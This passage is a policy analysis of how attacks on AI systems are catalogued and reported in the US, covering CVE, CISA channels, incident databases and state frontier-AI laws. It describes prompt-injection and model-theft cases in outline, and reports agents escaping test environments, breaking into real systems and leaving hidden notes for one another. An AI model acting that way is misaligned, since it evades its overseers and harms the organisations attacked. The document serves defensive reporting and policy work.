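In *Mind the Gap*, Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues argue that applying existing reporting methods to attacks on AI is "doomed to fail". They acknowledge that CVE can be useful for machine learning, and cite a flaw in the software library TensorFlow that has a CVE number. But they object that attacks on models differ from software bugs in ways that undermine the whole process. Their argument rests mainly on four of these differences, and the sample attacks support some of the four better than others.

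Outsiders can examine the faulty part of a published program, but companies keep their models and training data secret. This makes it hard to share or reproduce a flaw without giving away valuable property.

Secrecy is a weaker obstacle than it sounds. Aim Labs found EchoLeak without having Copilot's model, and plenty of ordinary commercial software is secret too. The CVE rules require "reasonable evidence" of a flaw, not a public demonstration. In the poisoned-package case, the code is public, so secrecy isn't an obstacle. In the stolen-weights case, investigators need to examine a network, not the model. Secrecy matters much more in the copying case, because only the developer has the query logs. It also matters once a company has repaired a hosted service, because outsiders can no longer rerun the attack to check the company's account.

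Bieringer and colleagues suggest identifying a flaw's root cause and demonstrating it on a public model. If a certain string makes one chatbot repeat its training data, for instance, other developers can try similar strings on theirs. An independent body would confirm that the public model shows the same weakness. Bieringer and colleagues admit that the root cause may be impossible to find.

A software bug sits in particular lines of code, but almost any AI model that accepts input can be vulnerable to hostile inputs. Bieringer and colleagues conclude that there is little point in cataloguing weaknesses that specialists already know about, and would rather record which ones attackers exploit.

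The CVE rules for weaknesses that spread from one product to others are awkward to apply to prompt injection. When products are vulnerable because they use a function of another product, each one that uses it insecurely gets its own CVE number if a secure use exists, but they all share one number if none does. Nobody knows a fully reliable way to let a language model read hostile text, so a strict reading could put every prompt injection flaw under a single number, which would be useless to an administrator. In practice, GitLab's flaw and EchoLeak have separate numbers, and the rules recommend separate numbers when it is uncertain whether a secure use exists.

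The premise is half right in the email case. All assistants of this type share the underlying weakness, but the route through Copilot was specific to that product. The premise is wrong for the poisoned package, because the LiteLLM attack affected two identifiable versions, and for the stolen weights, because the weakness is in one company's network. It is entirely right about copying, because any model that answers questions can help train another.

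A severity score for a model alone would also mean little, because the harm depends on how the model is used. Bieringer and colleagues give the example of an attack that makes a vision model confuse red with green, which is dangerous in a self-driving car but much less so at a supermarket checkout that identifies apples. Scoring makes more sense for a single product with a known use, such as GitLab.

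**Nobody is clearly responsible for the flaw.** Bad behaviour may come from the training data, a reused model or the surrounding code, and it may be impossible to prove which. Companies and teams also tend to assume security is somebody else's job.

Responsibility for EchoLeak was easy to assign because Microsoft sells the whole assistant. It would be harder to assign if a small firm had built the assistant on a rented model. The firm could blame the model for following an outsider's instructions, and the model's developer could blame the firm for giving it access to confidential files. In the poisoned-package case, an authority may, but need not, treat a product that someone has made malicious as a vulnerability, so whether the attack gets a catalogue number may depend on who handles the request. In the other two cases, the developer is clearly responsible.

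Ordinary software has the same problem. Daniel Larson of CISA told the CVE Program forum that AI tools were finding flaws in abandoned projects, where it may be unclear who should assign a CVE number. The programme can appoint someone to do that, but it has no power to assign the repair.

Many weaknesses in AI models have no known repair, and new attacks have often defeated developers' defences. This fits badly with the usual disclosure process, which gives the supplier time to repair a flaw before the public hears of it.

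The CVE rules recommend giving a flaw a number whether or not a fix exists. The difficulty is deciding when to publish. If no fix is coming, the finder has no clear point at which to stop keeping the flaw secret, and publishing it may give attackers a working method. Bieringer and colleagues propose that companies collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, so that everyone can use them to strengthen the next version of a system. That seems sensible for jailbreaks, where one more example rarely changes much, but it would be a poor way to handle a flaw like EchoLeak, which needed a quick, private repair.

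Microsoft could close EchoLeak's route but not the general weakness behind it, so researchers may well find other routes. Removing the bad versions of the poisoned package protects new users but does nothing about passwords already stolen. A patch cannot undo the theft of a model's weights. A developer can block suspicious accounts or limit queries to make copying a model harder, but this will also hurt some honest customers.

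Bieringer and colleagues also predicted that AI would produce too many reports for a process that relies on careful human work, because an attack can succeed on one query and fail on the next. The process is now overloaded, but this is because AI has become good at finding ordinary bugs.

### The case for extending the existing system

The CVE Program's working group on AI, by contrast, thinks most issues arise in the applications built on models, not in the models themselves (CVE Board, 2025). In October 2025 it showed the Board a draft playbook on when a flaw in an AI product should get a CVE number. The draft covered prompt injection and "deserialization" bugs, in which opening a saved model file can run an attacker's code. If the group is right, most AI flaws have a supplier, a version and a possible fix, and cataloguing them requires clearer guidance more than a new institution.

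Under the existing rules, an authority may not refuse a number solely because the product uses AI, and should lean towards assigning one if it cannot decide. CWE, the companion list of weakness types, has also grown. According to Cisco, a working group added an entry for software that fails to check AI-generated output and updated another on hostile inputs to recognition systems. GitLab's record uses an entry written specifically for prompts to language models.

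Maugeri's finding that two-thirds of AI-related records concern traditional flaws gives the working group less support than it seems to, because CVE contains only flaws that fit its rules and that someone submitted. If weaknesses in models fit those rules badly, they will be rare in the records however common they are.

One rule probably keeps many AI flaws out of vulnerability catalogues. Under it, the ability to get around an "inherently imperfect" detection or protection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability. A model's refusals and the filters that look for injected prompts are both imperfect in this sense, so on that reading most jailbreaks do not qualify. EchoLeak qualified because it exposed private data; fooling Microsoft's classifier would not have been enough. The rule is reasonable for antivirus software, which always misses something, but it leaves flaws in model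 behaviour without a public catalogue.

Some researchers want a parallel process for those flaws. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed standard flaw reports for general-purpose AI, legal protection for outside testers who follow agreed rules, and a way to pass each report to all the developers it might concern. Sharing reports this way directly addresses weaknesses that many models have in common, which a numbering system organised by product handles poorly. Neither CVE nor the proposed process would record a theft of model weights, but the two can work alongside each other. CVE can take flaws in assistants, libraries and agent tools, where it already works tolerably, and a separate channel can take flaws in how models behave.

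### Whether anyone was attacked

A vulnerability record describes what an attacker could do, and most flaws never become attacks that anyone detects. According to Cornelißen, VulnCheck puts the share of flaws that attackers exploit at a steady 1.4% or so. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a share of about 1% for flaws discovered with AI.

Even experts who track exploitation get very different totals. VulnCheck's percentage would imply around 1,400 exploited flaws among this year's records. Google's researchers counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited between January and August, up from 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*). Different dates cannot explain most of that gap, so the two presumably accept different evidence that an attack took place.

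The "none" in GitLab's record means that CISA knew of no attacks and no published method of attack when it made the assessment. An attack could still have happened without anyone noticing. An entry in the exploited catalogue is stronger evidence, because it establishes that someone has used the flaw in an attack. But readers cannot learn from the Langflow entry how many organisations attackers broke into, what they took or whether any victim's models were affected.

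CISA also requires a CVE number and a clear remedy before it lists a flaw, and many attacks on AI involve neither. An intruder who copies model weights with an employee's stolen password has exploited no numbered flaw. If the intruder came in through a faulty firewall, CISA might list the firewall flaw, but the entry wouldn't mention the theft. The accounts in the copying case used the model much as customers do. The evidence of an attack on a hosted assistant like Copilot is in the operator's logs, so the public will hear of the attack only if the operator looks for it and decides to tell someone.

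## Voluntary reporting and public incident databases

A private company that finds an attack on its AI system does not currently have to tell CISA. Only civilian federal agencies must report incidents to it (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026), and a rule that would extend this duty to critical infrastructure still awaits White House approval. Everyone else reports voluntarily. These reports can contain details that no journalist would find, but outsiders cannot see how many CISA receives. People outside government mostly learn of attacks from public databases, whose editors work largely from news stories. Anyone can count the entries, but many describe something other than an attack on AI.

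### CISA's playbook

CISA wrote its AI playbook for the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which it exchanges threat information with companies. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed to the playbook, Axios reported when it came out in January 2025. It has a checklist for ongoing attacks, which the employer in the email case would use, and another for new vulnerabilities, which somebody who found a flaw like EchoLeak would use. It also gives directions for less clear situations, such as suspicious behaviour or a newly published report about a group of attackers. The playbook explains how shared information is protected and what the agency does with it, according to CISA (2025).

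Much of the playbook came out of two exercises in 2024. Microsoft hosted the first in Northern Virginia. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, hosted the second in San Francisco, where participants worked through a simulated AI security incident aimed at the financial sector. Eric Wenger of Cisco told Axios that the exercises let companies meet officials in person and reassure themselves about how the government would use their information. People who helped create the playbook said it resulted from three and a half years of building trust.

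That kind of trust depends on particular people staying in their jobs, and many have left. CISA had about 3,400 federal employees when the playbook appeared. More than a thousand staff have since left, including key experts on AI security, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), an industry source complained that the cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with. Nick Andersen, the acting director, insists that CISA is ready for a leading role in AI security. One anonymous complaint is thin evidence, and the source also praised the experience of many who remain. Still, a checklist is less useful if companies no longer know who will read it.

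CISA does not appear to have published figures on how often companies have used the checklists, so it is impossible to tell whether the playbook has led to hundreds of useful warnings or almost none.

### The incident form of November 2026

Companies can also use CISA's general form for cyber incidents. In August 2024 CISA moved it to a portal where people can save a report, update it later and share it with colleagues or clients. The option to update a report suits attacks on AI quite well, because a company may need weeks to work out what an attacker did to a model.

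On 9 November 2026 CISA released a more detailed version. According to Mascellino, a company now states whether the incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider. The company also describes what it observed using the terms of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of methods for attacking conventional computer systems. CISA can keep the submitted information confidential under an existing programme for critical infrastructure. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said the agency uses the reports to identify new campaigns and warn potential targets.

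Mascellino's account of the changes mentions no question about AI. MITRE's other catalogue, ATLAS, has terms for prompt injection, data poisoning and model extraction, but the account does not mention ATLAS either. The four sample attacks suggest how much this matters:

- A company hit by the poisoned package could complete the form easily, because tampered code that steals passwords is malware.
- The stolen-weights case fits almost as well. ATT&CK has terms for breaking into a network and copying files, although a reader would not know that the stolen file was a model unless the developer volunteered it.
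- The email case is awkward. The attacker deceived a language model, so "social engineering" describes the method only by analogy.
- The copying case fits none of the four types, since the accounts sent ordinary queries to a public service.

If the form lacks a field for AI, CISA's analysts would have to read the descriptions to find out which reports involved an attack on a model. The agency wants better data to connect incidents that look separate, but two companies might describe the same prompt injection campaign in different words. One extra question, asking whether and how the incident affected an AI system, would add very little work for companies.

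### Sharing centres, planned and proposed

MITRE's initiative for sharing AI incidents is another confidential channel. Bieringer and colleagues describe it as a general scheme, so it is not limited to attacks, and they consider their own reporting form more detailed about a system's purpose, suppliers and defences. MITRE does not seem to have released figures on use either, though it could publish an annual total without revealing who had reported.

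In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House promised an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. Industries such as water, finance and healthcare already have such centres, which collect threat information from members and pass it on to the others. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, is to lead the AI version.

The centre does not appear to have opened. In February 2026 Andersen called the plan a "pre-decisional memo" and knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Officials were still discussing how to divide leadership between government and industry, and did not want to duplicate what companies already had. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Andersen also hoped to design the centre well enough that industry would not later feel the need for a parallel group.

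Parallel groups have appeared anyway. A separate organisation, also named AI-ISAC, announced its launch in *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), and people searching for the government's centre may easily confuse the two. In August 2026 a group of more than 120 technology organisations led by Nvidia proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Under the draft principles described in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), members would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, affected organisations would receive timely notice, and no single vendor could control the findings. The exchange could also publish tests and detection rules based on the findings.

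SAFE could collect events that do not fit vulnerability catalogues. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that near misses would be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news. But SAFE is still a proposal, and its backers want it to emphasise shared learning over blame or enforcement, so a company would lose nothing by keeping quiet.

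IT-ISAC, the existing information-sharing centre for information technology companies, argues that the government does not need to create a new centre for AI-based threats. It points out that attackers also use phishing and customised malware, and neither has its own centre. This argument is strong for AI-enabled attacks. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write a more convincing fake email to a bank, the bank can still report it to the finance industry's centre.

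The argument is weaker for attacks on AI. A hospital, a bank and a water company may all use the same AI assistant, and an attacker who finds a way to fool it could try the method on each. If each victim reported only to its own industry's centre, three groups of analysts would each see one odd event. The assistant's supplier would be better placed to see the pattern, and it might already belong to IT-ISAC. The gap may therefore be in how centres share information with each other, and adding another centre may not be the best way to close it.

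### Legal protection for companies that share

A company's lawyers may advise against using any of these channels, because a report of an attack can become evidence in a lawsuit or a regulator's investigation. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (often called "CISA 2015", though it is separate from the agency) reduces that risk. It authorises companies to share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with one another or the federal government, as EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) explains. It protects them from liability for specified kinds of monitoring and sharing. It also gives them antitrust protection and exempts what they share from disclosure requirements, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

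As of early December 2026, the Act is in force but due to expire on 11 December. It has lapsed twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026. Congress last extended it in September 2026 through a short-term funding law (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). Companies can still share information during a lapse, but the Act's protections do not cover new activity.

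The main obstacle to a longer renewal is a demand to add a speech provision, rather than disagreement over the Act itself. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, insists that any long-term renewal also bar federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Senators Gary Peters and Mike Rounds have proposed a ten-year extension with nothing attached. Industry groups, including banks and utilities, have asked Congress to extend the protections to 2035 through the annual defence bill, as DiMolfetta reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). The House passed a version of that bill with the extension in July.

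It is uncertain how much the interruptions have hurt information sharing. The industry groups say that how quickly defenders share depends on the legal certainty the Act provides. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association of security companies that share threat information, has not seen much change without a long-term extension. Daniel is well placed to notice a decline among companies that already share, but those companies have established contacts and agreements and are probably the least likely to stop. A company considering its first report about an AI system has more reason to hesitate, and Daniel might never hear about it if the company decided not to report.

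The Act has another weakness for AI. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, relayed experts' concerns that uncertainty over liability was a major cause of reluctance to share information about AI tools. It added that AI-specific threats are difficult to report because the Act predates generative AI. One of its 16 policy options was long-term liability protection, Bureaucracy Times reports.

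In the sample poisoned-package attack, the names of the bad versions are plainly threat information, and sharing them reveals little about anyone else. In the sample copying attack, the useful evidence is a large collection of queries from customer accounts, some of which may belong to innocent people. A lawyer might reasonably doubt whether the whole collection counts as a threat indicator. Congress could reduce that doubt by adding examples of attacks on AI to the Act, which would help AI reporting more than another extension of the existing text.

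Companies have also lost protection for discussions with officials. The Department of Homeland Security dismantled a council where government and critical infrastructure companies discussed threats, then established a successor 15 months later. The old council protected participants from liability, and executives could discuss incidents as a group without fear of antitrust or regulatory trouble. The new one lacks that protection, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. The 2015 Act may not replace that protection, because a frank discussion of an incident covers mistakes and costs as well as threat indicators.

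### The White House task force and the guidance on agents

In 2026 the White House began to take more interest in AI incidents, but mostly in attacks carried out with AI. In July it set up a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share software vulnerabilities that AI systems have found. *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), a Reuters report published in Claims Journal, describes the group as a way to avoid duplicated work on those vulnerabilities, but does not mention reports of attacks on the AI systems themselves.

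On 4 October President Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", after his preferred term for AI. Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with critical infrastructure, AI companies and civil society groups (Geller, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, 2026). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started its 120-day work period (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). It also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models. One of its three subcommittees deals with incident reporting and response.

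At a meeting on 12 November, members of Trump's AI task force discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, links this to the summer's incidents in which AI agents attacked other organisations' systems. If the task force keeps its focus on attacks that use AI, a bank would have a clearer way to report such an attack than to report manipulation of its own AI assistant.

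The task force also discussed national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. These standards could matter more for attacks on AI, because the shared information might cover stolen model weights or prompt injection campaigns. EconoTimes stresses that Reuters, the original source, described a discussion, not an adopted rule. If the 120 days run from the October meeting, they end in mid-February 2027.

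CISA has been absent from public discussion of the task force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts warned that the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without CISA. The agency already has the incident form, the playbook and contacts with many of those operators. If the subcommittee designed a separate reporting process, companies would have one more place to report the same incidents.

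In October, CISA, the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI standards centre issued guidance on incidents involving AI agents. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the guidance followed a summer in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others escaped from test environments and broke into real organisations' systems. Townsend (2026) describes what appears to be the same document in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, and says it sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting such incidents.

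Most of the agencies' advice, as reported by Johnson, concerns containment. Developers should monitor agents with outside tools, look for hidden notes that agents could leave for one another, and avoid relying solely on other AI systems to supervise a test. They should also have policies for shutting down a model and involve executives in decisions about restarting it. The agencies also want developers to work with independent auditors.

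Some of this would also help a company under attack. If an agent starts sending files to a strange address, somebody may have hijacked it with hidden instructions, or it may have chosen a bad way to complete its task. The first alert could look the same in both cases, and the company needs the same logs and the same ability to stop the agent. It would therefore make sense to let a company report the event before it knows the cause and add the explanation later.

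### Counting entries in public databases

Most public databases depend less on companies' willingness to report, because their editors can use news articles and research papers. Bieringer and colleagues compared nine collections in July 2026, and the table groups their findings by origin and by whether the collection separates attacks on AI from other events.

| Collection | Run by | Entries, July 2026 | Main sources | Attacks on AI |
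|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Intergovernmental body | Over 16,600 | News, research papers | Mixed with other events |
| Huntr | Company | Over 2,300 | Submissions from users | Covers general software security |
| AI Risk Database | Company | Over 2,000 | Submissions from users | Covers only AI security |
| AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database | Non-profit | Over 1,500 | News, research papers | Mixed with other events |
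| AI Incident Database | Non-profit | Over 1,500 | News, research papers | Mixed with other events |
| Political Deepfakes Incidents Database | Academics | 200 | News | Covers only harmful uses of AI |
| Language Model Vulnerabilities and Exposures | Academics | 136 | News, research papers, submissions | Mixed with other events |
| Grosse and colleagues' collection | Academics | 32 | Anonymous reports | Mixed with other events |
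| MITRE ATLAS case studies | MITRE | 31 | News, research papers | Mixed with other events |

The OECD monitor is by far the largest and has grown quickly. It had more than 4,500 entries in a June 2025 version of the comparison, and more than tripled in 13 months. This growth does not show that attacks on AI tripled, because the monitor also records accidents, unethical uses of AI and crimes committed with it. An increase in any of these would raise the total, as would more journalism about AI or a change in how the OECD finds and groups articles. Duplicate entries, like the two for the Hugging Face break-in, also inflate the total.

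Six of the nine collections use news reports, and journalists are more likely to hear about some attacks than others. In the poisoned-package case, outside researchers can examine the public code and write about it the same day. The copying case became news because Anthropic chose to publish its accusations. The stolen-weights and email cases may never become public. The databases will therefore tend to overrepresent attacks with public evidence.

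Some of the collections record weaknesses more than attacks. Huntr pays people who find flaws in AI software, and many of its findings belong in CVE. The AI Risk Database is the only one of the nine devoted solely to AI security, but its entries are submissions that others can reproduce, not necessarily attacks on real victims.

The small collections can be more informative than the large ones. Each of the 31 case studies in ATLAS shows how an attacker's techniques fit together in a particular attack or demonstration, which can teach a security team more than many short news summaries. The collection of 32 cases by Grosse and colleagues is the only one of the nine drawn from anonymous reports, and some of its cases involve people reverse-engineering existing models. Anonymity makes the cases hard to check, but it may also be why people were willing to describe them.

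The AI Incident Database and AVID fall between these extremes. Both include real attacks, such as search-engine poisoning in the AI Incident Database and a bypassed malware detector in AVID. They are among the seven of the nine collections that let researchers export the records, so somebody could pick out the attacks by hand. The resulting list of known attacks would be useful for studying methods, but not for calculating a rate, because nobody knows how many attacks never became public or how many AI systems were exposed to them.

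Bieringer and colleagues expect databases to rely less on news once reporting becomes mandatory, for instance under the EU's AI Act. That will happen only if the authorities publish at least part of what they receive.

### A common format for reports

Even if authorities and companies published more, their reports would be difficult to combine, because each organisation describes incidents in its own way. Bieringer and colleagues designed a reporting form to try to fix this. They began in mid-2024 by asking 12 experts, in calls of 30 to 60 minutes, what they would want in such a form. They then compared the answers with existing databases and research on AI security.

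The form separates a vulnerability from the incidents in which attackers exploit it. In the email case, the vulnerability record would include the assistant's model and exact version, its intended use, and any data, weights or code from other suppliers. It would also list the type of attack, prompt injection, and the attacker's goal. The incident record would add the date, the defences in place at the time, and the attacker's access, which in this case was the ability to send an email. It would also include any harm and legal violations, which of the three security properties failed, and whether the same thing could happen to other systems.

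The two records link to each other. If a second company suffered the same attack, it could file a new incident and attach it to the existing vulnerability, and an analyst would immediately see that both had the same problem. The supplier fields would be especially useful in the poisoned-package case, because everyone else would need to know whether they use the same package.

To test the form, two members of the group first applied it to 16 incidents and revised the questions. The three members who then classified five incidents with the revised form measured their agreement with the Jaccard index, which compares two sets of labels. It divides the number of labels that appear in both sets by the number of different labels that appear in either:

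J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A score of 1 means the sets are identical, and 0 means they have nothing in common. Suppose two people label the email case. Both choose "language model", "office assistant", "prompt injection", "confidentiality" and "malicious intent". One adds "harm to property" and the other adds "no known harm". Together they used seven different labels and agreed on five, so the index is 5/7, or about 0.71.

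That is also the average the three coders reached, with scores between 0.65 and 0.78 for individual incidents. This is encouraging for a form with so many questions, and the index is fairly strict, since each person in the example agreed with the other on five out of six labels. But the test covered only five incidents, and the coders had helped design the form. A busy security officer who had never seen it might interpret the questions differently.

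The group also had ChatGPT label entries from the AI Incident Database. Its agreement with human coders was only about 0.55, or roughly six shared labels out of eleven. Bieringer and colleagues concluded that language models should assist human coders but not replace them. Current models may well do better, so the test would be worth repeating before anyone designs a large database around manual labelling.

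In late 2025 the form was chosen as the basis for a standard for exchanging descriptions of AI incidents at ETSI, a European body that sets technical standards for telecommunications and computing. Bieringer and colleagues describe the standard as established in one place but as still awaiting acceptance elsewhere, so a finished version may not be available yet. Adoption by ETSI would give software suppliers a reason to build the format into their products, but it would not oblige any company to send a report.

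Early reviewers called the form bureaucratic. Some questions ask for facts that the person reporting may not know, and others for facts that a company would not want to reveal. Bieringer and colleagues reply that users can skip any question, and they have not settled which ones should be compulsory. Optional questions make the form easier to adopt but its data less useful for statistics. If one company leaves out the type of attack and another leaves out the affected model, nobody can tell whether the two reports concern the same problem. A short set of compulsory questions would be safer, perhaps covering the date, the affected system, the type of attack and the security property that failed.

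Somebody would also have to number the reports, check them and remove duplicates. Bieringer and colleagues propose a governing body modelled on the authorities that assign CVE numbers, and acknowledge that reviewing reports could take considerable resources. An open submission page for AI incidents would probably attract as many duplicate and made-up reports as CVE now does, so the body would need enough staff to filter them out from the start.

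## Duties to report in United States law

Since January 2026, California has required the developers of the largest AI models to report certain incidents to the state. New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027. Older laws that protect critical infrastructure, investors and personal data cover far more companies and apply to some attacks on AI systems. As of December 2026, no federal law requires a private company to report an attack specifically because the target was an AI system.

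### The state laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) and Illinois's SB 315 all place the duty to report on a "frontier developer". The term covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only well-funded developers can afford. A company that only uses, hosts or resells such a model has no duty to report. The employer in the email case would therefore not have to report, nor would a hosting company if an intruder swapped its copy of someone else's model.

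Frontier developers must report incidents whatever their revenue. The laws reserve heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for large developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also limits fines to large developers, with a maximum of $1 million for a first failure to report and $3 million for later ones. The first fine is less than 0.2% of such a company's yearly revenue, so bad publicity is probably the bigger threat.

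Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which the three laws define in almost the same words. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the California law in a public archive of AI policy, lists four kinds:

- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights that "results in death or bodily injury"
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
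- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a frontier model that "uses deceptive techniques" against its developer to "subvert the controls or monitoring", outside a test meant to bring out that behaviour and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

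Only the clause about weights plainly describes an attack on an AI system, and it applies only if somebody dies or is hurt. In the stolen-weights case, the developer has nothing to report even after it confirms that the intruder has the whole model. It would have to report if it later discovered that the theft had led to an injury. But thieves have no reason to reveal which model they used in a crime, and the developer may never make the connection. Financial harm does not count under this clause, so a thief could use the copy for a $900 million fraud without triggering the duty.

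New York nearly had a broader law. The earlier version of the RAISE Act listed the theft of model weights, unauthorised use of a model and critical failures of safety controls among its safety incidents, according to the National Law Review. An event had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to the text published by the New York State Senate, but it did not have to have hurt anyone. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced that version's list with California's four kinds of incident, which gave developers a uniform definition across states but removed New York's duty to report stolen weights. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the change on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

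### Deadlines, recipients and what the public will see

The three laws differ more in procedure than in what they cover. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law has substantially the same core requirements as the laws in the other two states.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
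| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after concluding, or having reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that one occurred |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| First annual summary | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

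In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The "reason to believe" test in New York and Illinois makes it harder for a company to delay a report by prolonging its investigation.

The reports can be short. California's form must cover the date, why the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. Developers submit it confidentially through the state's cybersecurity centre, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the Office of Emergency Services only has to review reports from developers.

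The public cannot obtain individual reports through state freedom-of-information laws. From 1 January 2027, California's emergency office must produce a yearly report for the legislature and the governor, with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Because there are so few frontier developers, almost any detail could identify one, and the first report may contain little beyond a count. If the count is zero, readers will not be able to tell whether developers had no serious incidents or had some that did not meet the definition.

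California's attorney general must produce a second yearly report, starting on the same date, about warnings from employees whose jobs involve these risks. It could show that staff were worried about events their employers never reported, but it too would omit names.

Also by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The law does not require it to review the definition of "critical safety incident". The agencies in New York and Illinois can recommend a wider range of changes, because their yearly reports must include any changes to the law that they recommend.

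Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, and could reveal trouble earlier. In New York, *Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026) lets the office share both the summaries and incident reports with other government bodies. California's and Illinois's laws expressly allow sharing incident reports but do not mention sharing the summaries, so a worrying summary might stay with the agency that received it.

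### Critical infrastructure and the delayed federal rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will eventually apply much more widely. It ordered CISA to write a rule requiring critical infrastructure companies to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA's 2024 proposal covered an estimated 316,000 organisations across 16 sectors, from energy and water to information technology, and exempted most small businesses.

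CISA was due to finish the rule by October 2025 but missed that date and a later target of May 2026. The White House began reviewing the final version on 1 October 2026 and had not released it by early December, so the duty to report does not exist yet.

The Act does not mention AI, and the final rule is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether CISA has added anything about AI. Many attacks on AI could still qualify, because the Act covers a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, as well as intrusions through a compromised supplier. The Act adopts CISA's usual definition of an incident but excludes events that only "imminently" endanger a system, so companies would not have to report every malicious email that a filter stopped. A large AI developer would probably count as part of the information technology sector.

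CIRCIA reports will be confidential, and regulators will not be able to base enforcement action on them. CISA must publish anonymised findings every quarter. If the rule includes a question about AI, these findings could become the first regular official figures on attacks against AI systems in the United States.

### Investors, personal data and government work

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, requires publicly traded companies to disclose material cyber incidents. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must file its disclosure within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, and it must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The filing is public immediately, unless the US attorney general finds that publication would endanger national security or public safety.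 Companies can leave out technical details if disclosing them would hamper their response.

Only this duty routinely produces a prompt public notice, but its purpose is to inform shareholders. A listed developer that lost the weights of its most expensive model would probably have to disclose the theft, since a competitor could end up with the product. If a much larger company lost the weights of a minor model, it might reasonably decide that investors would not care, even if the model were dangerous. A developer without publicly traded securities does not have this duty.

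All 50 states have laws that require companies to notify people when certain types of their personal data are stolen. The types vary by state but typically include a name combined with a Social Security number, bank account details or medical information. In California, a company has 30 days to notify affected residents. If there are more than 500, it must also send a sample notice to the attorney general, who posts it online.

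Model weights are not personal data in this sense, although the training data may contain a lot of it. Prompts are harder to classify. A user may paste a patient's record into a chatbot, and a company that stores millions of prompts may not know it has that record. If prompts leak, the company has to search them to work out whom to notify. A company that only processes prompts for another business generally has to alert that business, which then notifies the people affected, even if it had no part in causing the breach.

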